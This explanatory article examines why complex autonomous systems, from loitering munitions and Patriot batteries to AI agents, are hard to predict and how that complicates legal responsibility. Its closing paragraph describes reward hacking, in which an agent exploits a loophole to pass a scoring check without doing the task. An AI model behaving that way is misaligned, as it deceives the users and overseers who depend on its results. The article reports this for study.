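# Predictability of complex autonomous systems and why it complicates legal accountability

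## What do predictability and foreseeability mean?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include self-driving cars, software agents that book travel or edit code, and missiles that find their own targets. Users often cannot predict exactly what these systems will do, and prediction gets harder as the systems and their surroundings become more complex. This matters to lawyers because many rules on responsibility depend on what someone foresaw or should have foreseen. If a system causes harm that its user could not have foreseen, some of those rules no longer apply, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for the harm.

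Lawyers have worked on this problem longest with weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts specific types of arms, but they still have no binding agreement. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, regretted the outcome and urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban needs an agreed definition of "unpredictable", but people use the word in several senses.

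### Autonomy

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons either. Workable definitions are based on what the weapon does, regardless of how sophisticated it is. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) defines them as weapons that, after activation, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The user activates the weapon, but a match between its sensor data and a stored description of a type of target triggers the attack. The user therefore does not necessarily know, when activating the weapon, which object it will strike, or when or where.

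A system can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. In ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), an autonomous system is a closed loop in which sensors take in information, software processes it, and the machine acts on the result. A landmine comes close to meeting that description, and the US Department of Defense has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey that found 49 existing weapon systems within its definition, including air-defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple hand-written rules. Autonomy also comes in degrees. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe it as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals and distinguish it from intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action.

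### Predictability, reliability and understandability

Predictability is the extent to which a person can say in advance what a system will do in given circumstances. Reliability is how rarely the system fails. Understandability is how well a person can grasp why it does what it does. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) holds that an intelligent system should do what people expect (predictability) and do it for intelligible reasons (understandability). A system can meet either of these demands without meeting the other, and reliability is separate from both.

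Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two hypothetical examples that show how reliability differs from predictability. In the first, testing has shown that a targeting camera often mistakes trees for civilians. The camera is unreliable, but the soldiers know what error to look for and can allow for it. In the second, an infrared sensor that has passed all its tests registers the heat of several clustered radiators as a group of people. This might be its only error in years, but nobody would be watching for it, and the soldiers would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after they had fired.

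A system can also be understandable without being fully predictable. Anyone can understand that a landmine explodes when enough weight presses on it, and a good one does so every time, but the person who lays it cannot say who will step on it or when. The ICRC describes such a weapon as predictable in a narrow sense, because its process is known, and unpredictable in a broad sense, because its outcome is not. Conversely, a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules, might sort parts on a factory line the same way a million times even though its engineers cannot explain how it tells them apart.

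The broad sense usually matters more legally because the rules on attacks protect people and objects from an attack's effects. A commander who knows the trigger but not the outcome has little basis for judging whether civilians will be harmed.

Predictability varies with where a machine is used and what the person making the prediction knows. Spazian and colleagues deny that it is static or universally measurable. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, adds that if a machine keeps learning in service, a soldier can foresee what it will do only by knowing both how the model works and what that particular unit has learned since it left the factory. A developer with access to the test logs may foresee an error that a user in the field could not. "Predictable" therefore means predictable by a particular person in particular conditions, and a court judging a particular defendant would have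 to specify both.

### How often, and which one

Predicting how often a system fails is a different task from predicting a particular failure, and much of the legal argument depends on this distinction.

Suppose testers run a system 100 times and see five errors. Their best estimate of the error rate is 5 per cent, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. If the 5 per cent estimate is correct and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, in the next 20 uses and more than 99 per cent in the next 100. A user who knows the test results can therefore be almost sure that an error will eventually occur, but cannot tell from them which use it will be, what the system will hit by mistake, or whether anyone will be nearby. The estimate also applies only if the conditions of use resemble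 those of the test.

Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, describes failures of autonomous systems as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. In UNIDIR's announcement of the study, he called autonomous systems unique among complex weapons in this respect, which is probably too strong. Bo and colleagues note that accident researchers have made much the same point about complex machinery in general. These researchers argue that when many parts depend tightly on one another, some accidents are bound to happen over a long enough time, and designers may not find the hidden faults beforehand. But an autonomous system also chooses what to act upon, so a fault can send it to the wrong target.

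Spazian and colleagues point out that it may not be possible to hold people responsible for harm from a technical fault they could not specifically anticipate. But everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may itself be a reason to anticipate harm, even for someone who cannot say when or how it will happen. Whether the harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends on how specifically one describes it. It is close to certain that a system will make some mistake, but nobody may have been able to foresee that it would mistake a particular object for a target on a particular afternoon. Some writers conclude that such cases leave a responsibility gap, meaning a wrong for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

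### Who can be responsible

A machine cannot be held accountable. In 2019 the group of government experts that meets under the conventional weapons treaty adopted a guiding principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, gives the court power over natural persons only. Responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does must therefore rest with a state, with individual people, or with both.

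State responsibility is the set of rules under which a state answers to other states for breaking international law. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in a series of articles. Lawyers widely regard these as customary law, which applies to every state, although they are not a binding treaty. An act is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to a state, as the conduct of its armed forces is, and breaches one of that state's international obligations. The articles contain no general requirement of fault or damage, and whether either is necessary depends on the obligation. The Commission's commentary, reproduced by the human rights institute IHRDA, gives the example of a treaty that requires states to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it is in breach, and no other state needs to show a loss. A state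 that has committed a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing and make full reparation for the injury.

Criminal liability falls on individual people. A prosecutor has to prove a material element, roughly what the accused did or failed to do, and a mental element (mens rea), the state of mind that the crime requires. In war, the main crimes come from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which among other things forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that can be expected to harm them excessively. Only serious violations of IHL are war crimes, so a state may breach IHL without any individual committing a crime. One attack may also make both the state and an individual responsible. People can be liable for committing a war crime, for ordering or contributing to one, and, if they are superiors, for failing to prevent one. In civilian life, each country's ordinary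 criminal law applies, for instance when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian.

### Foreseeability and the scale of mental states

Foreseeability is the legal question of whether a person or state foresaw, or should have foreseen, a harm or the risk of it. It overlaps with predictability, but an engineer can measure how well people predict a machine, while a court decides after the event whether someone *should* have foreseen its behaviour, which is a judgement about the care that person owed.

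Foreseeability matters more in some branches of law than in others. Scherer explains that in traditional American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, defendants were not liable for an injury they could not have foreseen, even if it would not have happened without their conduct. The law did not treat that conduct as the injury's legal cause. Many American states, he adds, have since dropped foreseeability from the test for legal cause and instead ask whether the defendant created or increased the risk, which is an easier question to answer about an unpredictable machine.

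In criminal law, foreseeability matters mainly to the mental element of an offence. Legal systems rank mental states on a scale, and the lower ones require less foresight. The table uses the example of an owner who burns down a disused warehouse, killing a man asleep inside.

| Mental state | What the person must have foreseen | The warehouse owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct intent | The result, as the thing aimed at | Lights the fire in order to kill him |
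| Indirect intent (virtual certainty) | That the result was practically certain, though it was not the aim | Wants to clear the site and knows he is locked inside |
| Dolus eventualis | That the result might happen (on some definitions, that it was likely), while accepting it | Thinks someone may be inside and is reconciled to his death |
| Recklessness | A risk of the result, which there was no justification for taking | Thinks someone may be inside, hopes not, and lights the fire anyway |
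| Negligence | Nothing, provided a reasonable person would have noticed the risk | Never thinks of it, though people are known to sleep there |
| Liability without fault | Nothing, and it does not matter whether anyone could have | Searches every room first, and is liable all the same |

The second row is stricter than it may look. In the English case of Nedrick, quoted in E-Law Resources' *Mens rea*, the Court of Appeal held that a jury may infer intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant appreciated that it was. The House of Lords later kept the test with small changes. American law based on the Model Penal Code requires practical certainty and uses the term "knowingly" for this state of mind. According to Bo and colleagues, civil-law systems, which include most of continental Europe, may require only that the person foresaw the result as highly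 probable.

Dolus eventualis is a civil-law concept and recklessness a common-law one, and lawyers have long argued about how they differ. Both require actual awareness of a risk. The usual view is that dolus eventualis also requires the person to approve of the result, accept it, or not care about it. In England, the owner who hopes the building is empty would be reckless, which can count as something near intent. A German court would treat the same state of mind as only conscious negligence, a lesser form of fault, if she seriously trusted that nobody would die.

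Negligence depends on what a person should have foreseen, rather than what they did foresee. One definition that Bo and colleagues report is the fault of not knowing when there is a duty to know. They add that, as a rule, a crime requires intent, and negligence is punishable only where the law explicitly provides for it. They classify unintended harm from autonomous weapons as recklessness or dolus eventualis if the user foresaw the risk, as negligence if the user did not foresee it but could have, and as an accident if the harm was unforeseeable. Liability without fault does not depend on foresight, and some countries recognise criminal offences of this kind.

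### The radar case

A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then flies into it and explodes. Some existing models can attack radars autonomously, recognising them by their radio signals. The ICRC points out that such a weapon can be very reliable at finding and hitting the right type of radar even though its user does not know which radar it will attack, when or where, or whether civilians are nearby.

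In a hypothetical war between two states, one side has a loitering munition that hunts air-defence radars. On the test range, it picked a wrong object in 5 of 100 engagements. The user sends it over an enemy port city full of civilian radars, and it destroys one on the roof of a hospital. Nobody on the attacking side wanted this or specifically expected it.

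## Why does complexity make behaviour harder to predict?

A system becomes more complex as more parts and conditions affect what it does, and as these affect one another in more ways. The munition in the radar case picked a wrong object in five of its 100 engagements on the test range, but a port city differs from a test range in more ways than the testers could have listed. It has ships' radars and weather radars, signals that bounce off buildings, and an enemy trying to protect his air defences. Greater complexity makes prediction harder for several reasons, most of which also apply to systems without artificial intelligence.

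### Combinations of conditions

Suppose that 20 features of the surroundings affect what a system does, such as the light, the rain and the number of vehicles nearby, and that each can take five values. That makes 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. Testing a million of them a day would take about 260,000 years, and one more such feature would multiply the time by five.

Instead of testing every combination, engineers assume that most combinations behave alike and that most faults need only one or two conditions to trigger them. There are only 4,750 ways to pair a value of one feature with a value of another, and each test run covers 190 of those pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover them all. This catches many faults, but it can miss one that appears only when five or six ordinary conditions occur together.

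The list of features is never complete either, so the 95 trillion combinations include only conditions that somebody thought of. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) point out in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people invent new objects after a system goes on sale, that customers take it to places its developers never considered, and that developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money.

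### Tight coupling

Some accidents happen without any part breaking. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a space probe. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief spurious signal, as engineers expected. The software engineers had instructions to treat such a signal as a sign of landing, so the program shut down the engines too early and the probe crashed. Both the legs and the software met their specifications, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

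In another of Leveson's cases, a Navy pilot aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft in front and fired, as part of a planned test. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software launched a better-placed missile instead, which was live. The software was designed to make this substitution, but apparently nobody involved knew that.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory from such cases about systems with two properties. Their parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one spreads quickly to others because there is little slack to absorb it. Perrow argued that accidents in these systems are "normal" in that they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

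Better management does not obviously help. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that tight coupling calls for central control, because small mishaps escalate fast, while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the problem, and an organisation cannot fully have both. Ding's example of an unpredictable interaction is from 1979, when data from a training tape entered the United States' warning computers at the same time as a momentary circuit failure in a ground station. The false alarm led the United States to begin preparing to retaliate against a Soviet nuclear attack.

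Some of Perrow's critics study "high reliability organisations" such as the crews of American nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, which run complex and dangerous machinery with excellent safety records. They credit experienced operators and a habit of learning from failures. Ding objects instead that somebody often knew about the fault. In 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the Patriot's software got worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the machine. In a similar case, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet over the Red Sea in 2024, and investigators found the incident entirely avoidable, according to Air Force Times'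 *Five minutes of chaos*.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Perrow predicted that accidents of some sort would keep happening, whereas his critics examine individual accidents afterwards, when the causes are easy to see. Each accident in a series could be avoidable even if nobody could have avoided them all. Ding's point is more important for questions of responsibility, though, because it matters a great deal whether anyone knew of the fault beforehand.

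### Learned behaviour

An engineer can, at least in principle, read the rule that made a hand-written program act as it did, but nobody writes such a rule for a neural network. Its developers choose training examples and a measure of success, and the training process adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well. A network can score well for reasons nobody intended. For example, if most of the training pictures of tanks show them among trees, it may rely partly on the trees to identify tanks.

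Complex systems can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. The paper calls this problem brittleness and notes that performance can fall sharply after changes that a person would expect to be irrelevant. These failures are hard to anticipate because people predict a machine's behaviour partly by judging whether a new situation resembles the old ones, and a network may respond to quite different similarities from those people notice. The size of the drop in performance varies between systems, and researchers now measure it directly in current AI agents.

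Testing can even make behaviour harder to predict. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers train it on many climates but then adjust it repeatedly after field tests in temperate Europe. The weapon may then perform badly in the tropics, even though its training included them. They contrast modern systems with the Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting loitering munition from the 1980s. They consider the Harpy predictable because its tracking functions are simple, but it is predictable only in the ICRC's narrow sense.

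Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, add that poor or biased data can produce unpredictable outcomes, and that a system's opacity makes it harder to judge beforehand how far to trust it. Opacity may also hinder investigators afterwards.

### Feedback

When a self-driving car steers slightly wrong, it changes what its camera sees next, whereas a program that sorts photographs can mislabel one without changing the next.

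Suppose developers train a steering program on recordings of careful drivers, and on those recordings it makes an error in an average of one step out of 1,000. If it recovers from each error when driving, it will average one error in 1,000 steps. But the recordings may contain no examples of a car that has drifted towards the kerb. If the first error takes the car into a position the program never encountered in training, and it then gets every later step wrong, the average rises to about 368 errors in 1,000 steps. Testers who only replay the recordings cannot distinguish a program that recovers from one that doesn't, because both have the same error rate on recorded data.

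Feedback also limits how far ahead anyone can predict. When the munition in the radar case turns towards one signal, it moves out of range of some radars and into range of others. A gust of wind in the first minute of flight could affect which radar it meets twenty minutes later. Its user might be able to predict the first few seconds of the flight well but have little idea how it will end.

### Adversaries and other machines

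Enemies, unlike rain, try to exploit a system's weaknesses. Marron and colleagues observe that attackers look for vulnerabilities, which are by definition the things that developers did not prepare for. A failure rate measured on a test range is therefore a poor guide to performance against an intelligent opponent. If the enemy discovers which signals confuse the munition, he can set out cheap transmitters that produce them, and a fault that occurred in one engagement out of 20 may occur in nearly all of them.

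Other autonomous systems can cause trouble even when nobody intends harm. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program evidently set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each seller could have predicted what their own program would do, and either rule is harmless alone. But together the rules raised the price by more than a quarter each round, and it passed $23 million before anyone stepped in.

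Behaviour is even harder to predict on a battlefield, because developers cannot test their system against an enemy system they have never seen. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous border patrol that misclassifies warning shots as an attack and returns fire. If the other side's patrol is also autonomous, the exchange could escalate before any person understood it.

### Changes after testing

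Developers patch software, and some systems keep learning while in use, but test results strictly apply only to the version tested. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that models used to advise commanders may drift over time in ways their users cannot detect.

People can also change how they use a system. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. Its developers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. When the Patriot entered service in the 1980s, mainly as a defence against aircraft, Army guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. Upgrades later allowed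 it to engage ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step. After apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode in skies full of aircraft. The change was gradual, and there was no single point at which the Patriot became an obviously different weapon.

Freezing the software leaves known faults in place, as the unapplied fix at Dhahran shows. Frequent changes can be safe if people check them properly. Ding describes how an Air Force team repaired flight-planning software within 12 hours during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The team tested each change on a separate copy first and had officers on site to report what users needed.

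### What testing can establish

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it succeeds in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures in n trials, they can estimate an upper limit for p by setting this chance to 5 per cent, the conventional threshold for an implausible result. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

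Measuring how often rare failures happen takes an enormous amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much self-driving cars would need. Crashes on American roads then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the company changed the software significantly in those years, the earlier miles might no longer count.

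The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, but trials of software often aren't. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that every copy of a weapon may have the same flaw, so many could fail at once. A thousand identical drones meeting the same unfamiliar condition are closer to one trial than to a thousand independent trials.

Above all, the bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Ding describes an official review of trials of Aegis, the US Navy's automated air-defence system, which found that threats came only from a predictable area and that crews could tell a test was about to start when other aircraft left. The review came out in 1988, three weeks after an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, had shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The system had supplied accurate data about the airliner, but the crew misread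 it under the stress of an apparent attack. More trials of the same kind would have tightened the bound on the rate under test conditions, which had little to do with the rate in combat.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Programmers wrote the Patriot's classification rules by hand and its crews could stop it from firing, so it was simpler than many weapons that governments now worry about.

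In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Tornado should have answered the Patriot's coded identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query, but its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could also have queried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only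 a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

A test plan that varied these conditions one or two at a time could easily have missed the result. A working IFF set would have prevented the shootdown, and most of the other conditions were unremarkable on their own.

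Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a missile was fired. Hawley explains how this precaution failed on 2 April, when the Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a launcher fires as soon as it is ready. The interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead. This is tight coupling in Perrow's sense, because firing followed the order immediately and left no time for a second look.

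The false track came from radar interference. Ding adds that when several Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles, so the problem lay in the interaction between systems. In US Central Command's account, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), people at two batteries and a command centre then identified the track as a hostile missile, and each group became more confident because the others agreed. In that account, the command centre also ordered the launch, which is hard to reconcile with Hawley's version. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

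Investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was not negligent and had fired within the rules in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command disciplined nobody over either aircraft, although Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the "ready" order. Hawley thought that unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

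The Army knew from operational tests that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but never included this in operators' training, as Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The Defense Science Board noted that the IFF system had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Pilots were worried too. Nathan White, who died in the F/A-18, had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home, UPI (2003) reported.

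The error rates help to explain how crews could trust a system that was about to kill their allies. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, nine of them against real missiles, so 18 per cent were against friendly aircraft. Because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, even a minute rate of misclassification produced a large share of the apparent targets. The Defense Science Board thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly matched to the actual conditions. Such a mismatch, known as distribution shift, can evidently affect hand-written rules as well as trained networks.

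Hawley calls such incidents normal accidents. Ding accepts the label for the ghost tracks, which would have been difficult to discover during development, but not for the IFF failures, which operators and pilots already knew about. Ding's distinction fits the evidence better, because several people in a position to act could have described this kind of accident beforehand, even though nobody could have predicted which aircraft would be involved or on which night.

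### When complexity makes behaviour steadier

Adding parts to a system does not always make it less predictable. A car with cruise control is more complicated than one without it, yet its speed on a hilly road is easier to predict because the control loop measures and corrects each deviation. Feedback can make errors grow, if each one leads to another, or shrink, if the system corrects them. If developers give the steering program plenty of examples of drivers recovering from a drift, its average may fall back from 368 errors towards one.

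Redundancy can also help. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 uses, independently of each other, both will fail together only once in a million. The gain depends heavily on that independence. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, they will fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. The two batteries reported the same missile on 2 April, but if the same interference caused both reports, the second did little to confirm the first.

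Developers can also make a system's response to unforeseen events predictable. Marron and colleagues suggest general rules such as slowing down when the system cannot make sense of its surroundings. The equivalent for a loitering munition might be to abandon the attack and crash in an empty area.

Leveson, who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years, prefers to avoid complexity where possible. She credits simple mechanical devices and the deliberate avoidance of software for the record of preventing accidental nuclear detonations. She also cites the Space Shuttle's onboard software, which was advanced for its time and had very few errors in flight, as proof that software can be reliable. That reliability required very careful analysis of requirements beforehand, which few projects do. She considers AI unsuitable for nuclear command because nobody can yet provide the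 same assurance for it.

The easiest way to make a system more predictable is usually to narrow its task or surroundings. If its behaviour depends on eight features with five values each, there are 390,625 combinations. The laboratory that needed 260,000 years could test them all in less than half a day. Scharre thinks the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if people use them only in limited, controlled settings. Safeguard's automatic mode was reasonable at the edge of space for the same reason. Many states want the law to require limits on area and duration, which work partly by reducing the number of things that can go wrong.

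They also change what harm a failure can do. If the user in the radar case sent the munition over a remote air base instead of a city, it might still pick the wrong object just as often, but no hospital would be within its reach. The user could then predict the harm fairly well without being able to predict the error. This would make the weapon less useful, though, and Leveson doubts that leaders will give up as much capability as real simplicity would require.

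### Why users know less than developers

Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict how it will behave in a given environment, including when it will fail, and the ability to step in when something goes wrong. A user who has launched a munition and lost contact with it can no longer step in, so control depends entirely on the earlier prediction.

Developers hold most of the information a user would need to predict a system's behaviour. They choose the criteria or the training data, see the early failures, and know which conditions they decided to leave out. A user may get a manual, a training course and an overall error rate. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage, often years before any user sees the finished system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy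 group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), likewise treats brittleness and opacity as problems for designers to solve, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

A weapon's crew knows less about its faults than its developers do, and training can widen that gap. According to Hawley's 2007 study, the Patriot community taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Crews trained this way have less reason to suspect that the system has faults.

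Users know some things that developers do not, mainly about where and how a system is used. At Dhahran, the specialists knew that the timing error grew while the computer was running, and the crew knew how long it had been running. Neither fact was dangerous by itself, and nobody connected the two in time. The same could easily happen in the radar case. The developer may know that the munition confuses certain civilian radars with military ones, while the user knows that the city is full of civilian radars. Only someone who knew both could easily foresee the strike on the hospital.

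## How predictable are current systems, and how well do people predict them?

One way to measure unpredictability is to give a system the same task several times and record how often the result changes. Most of the recent tests of this kind have been on AI agents, programs that use a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) to carry out tasks such as changing a flight booking or repairing code. Agents are easier to test than missiles or cars because researchers can run thousands of trials without damaging equipment.

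### Repeating the same task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

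Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where they could, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. In further runs, they reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and gave the agent's tools a 20 per cent chance of failing.

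Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in four of the five runs has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because in both cases the user knows what to expect. If success were as random as a coin toss, the score would average about 0.2, because five tosses never split evenly.

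Consistency improved little over the 24 months, even though accuracy rose substantially. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. Overall reliability, which combines several measures, rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

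Consistency depends partly on accuracy, though. An agent that succeeded in 99 per cent of all runs would have a consistency score of at least 0.96, so the finding is about tasks that models still fail fairly often. Stronger models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, have since been released and may do better on these tasks, but users are likely to give them harder work.

The agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many had more trouble with reworded requests. A user who has watched an agent handle "cancel my subscription" would expect it to handle "end my plan" too.

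Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agents after each task how confident they were that they had succeeded. They checked these confidence ratings for calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks it rates at 80 per cent confidence. An agent with good discrimination gives higher ratings to the tasks it got right than to those it got wrong. An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify the failures.

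Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Recent agents therefore give a better idea of how often they fail, but often not of which tasks they failed. Even good discrimination would be of limited use to someone deciding whether to start a task, because the agents rated themselves only after acting.

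Agents also broke fewer rules as models improved. On τ-bench the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare. Another AI model identified the violations, so its mistakes affect these figures. The researchers also ran each benchmark with only one program connecting the models to their tools, and a different program might have given different results.

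Mistakes in a test can make a system look unpredictable. Agents appeared more overconfident on the full set of 50 airline tasks than on the 26 tasks without known errors, partly because the answer key marked some correct solutions as wrong.

Unpredictability matters more when no person checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

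### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a system makes the same mistake every time, testers can find it and warn users. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent in this way. They ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into squared bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual results around the average.

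For coding tasks, they checked whether the agent's code passed automatic tests. Suppose the code passes one test in 24 of 30 runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean squared error is 0.2. The average result is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of the target of 1, so squared bias is 0.04. Variance makes up the other 0.16, or 80 per cent of the error. If the code failed the test in every run, the error would be 1 and all of it would be bias.

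The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks, and questions about AI safety. All of these models came out in 2025, and much stronger ones have followed.

Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the models' error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since models reason for longer about hard questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were still less consistent, although they were about as accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently in nearly every run.

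Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy and comes from a single model family. In small networks that the team trained on an artificial mathematical task, variance similarly made up more of the error as the networks grew.

Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of future AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, though this extrapolates far beyond the models they tested. A system that fails erratically is less likely to work persistently against its users, but its failures are harder to anticipate than those of a camera that always mistakes trees for civilians.

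Combining several attempts at the same question reduced the inconsistency. This works when attempts use few resources and do no harm, as when an agent drafts code several times before anyone runs it. A weapon could classify an object several times before firing, but it cannot average several strikes. Averaging also does not correct errors that are consistent across attempts.

### Cheating

An agent can also complete a task in a way its user did not want. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent exploits a loophole in the way its work is scored. For example, a program rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the task.

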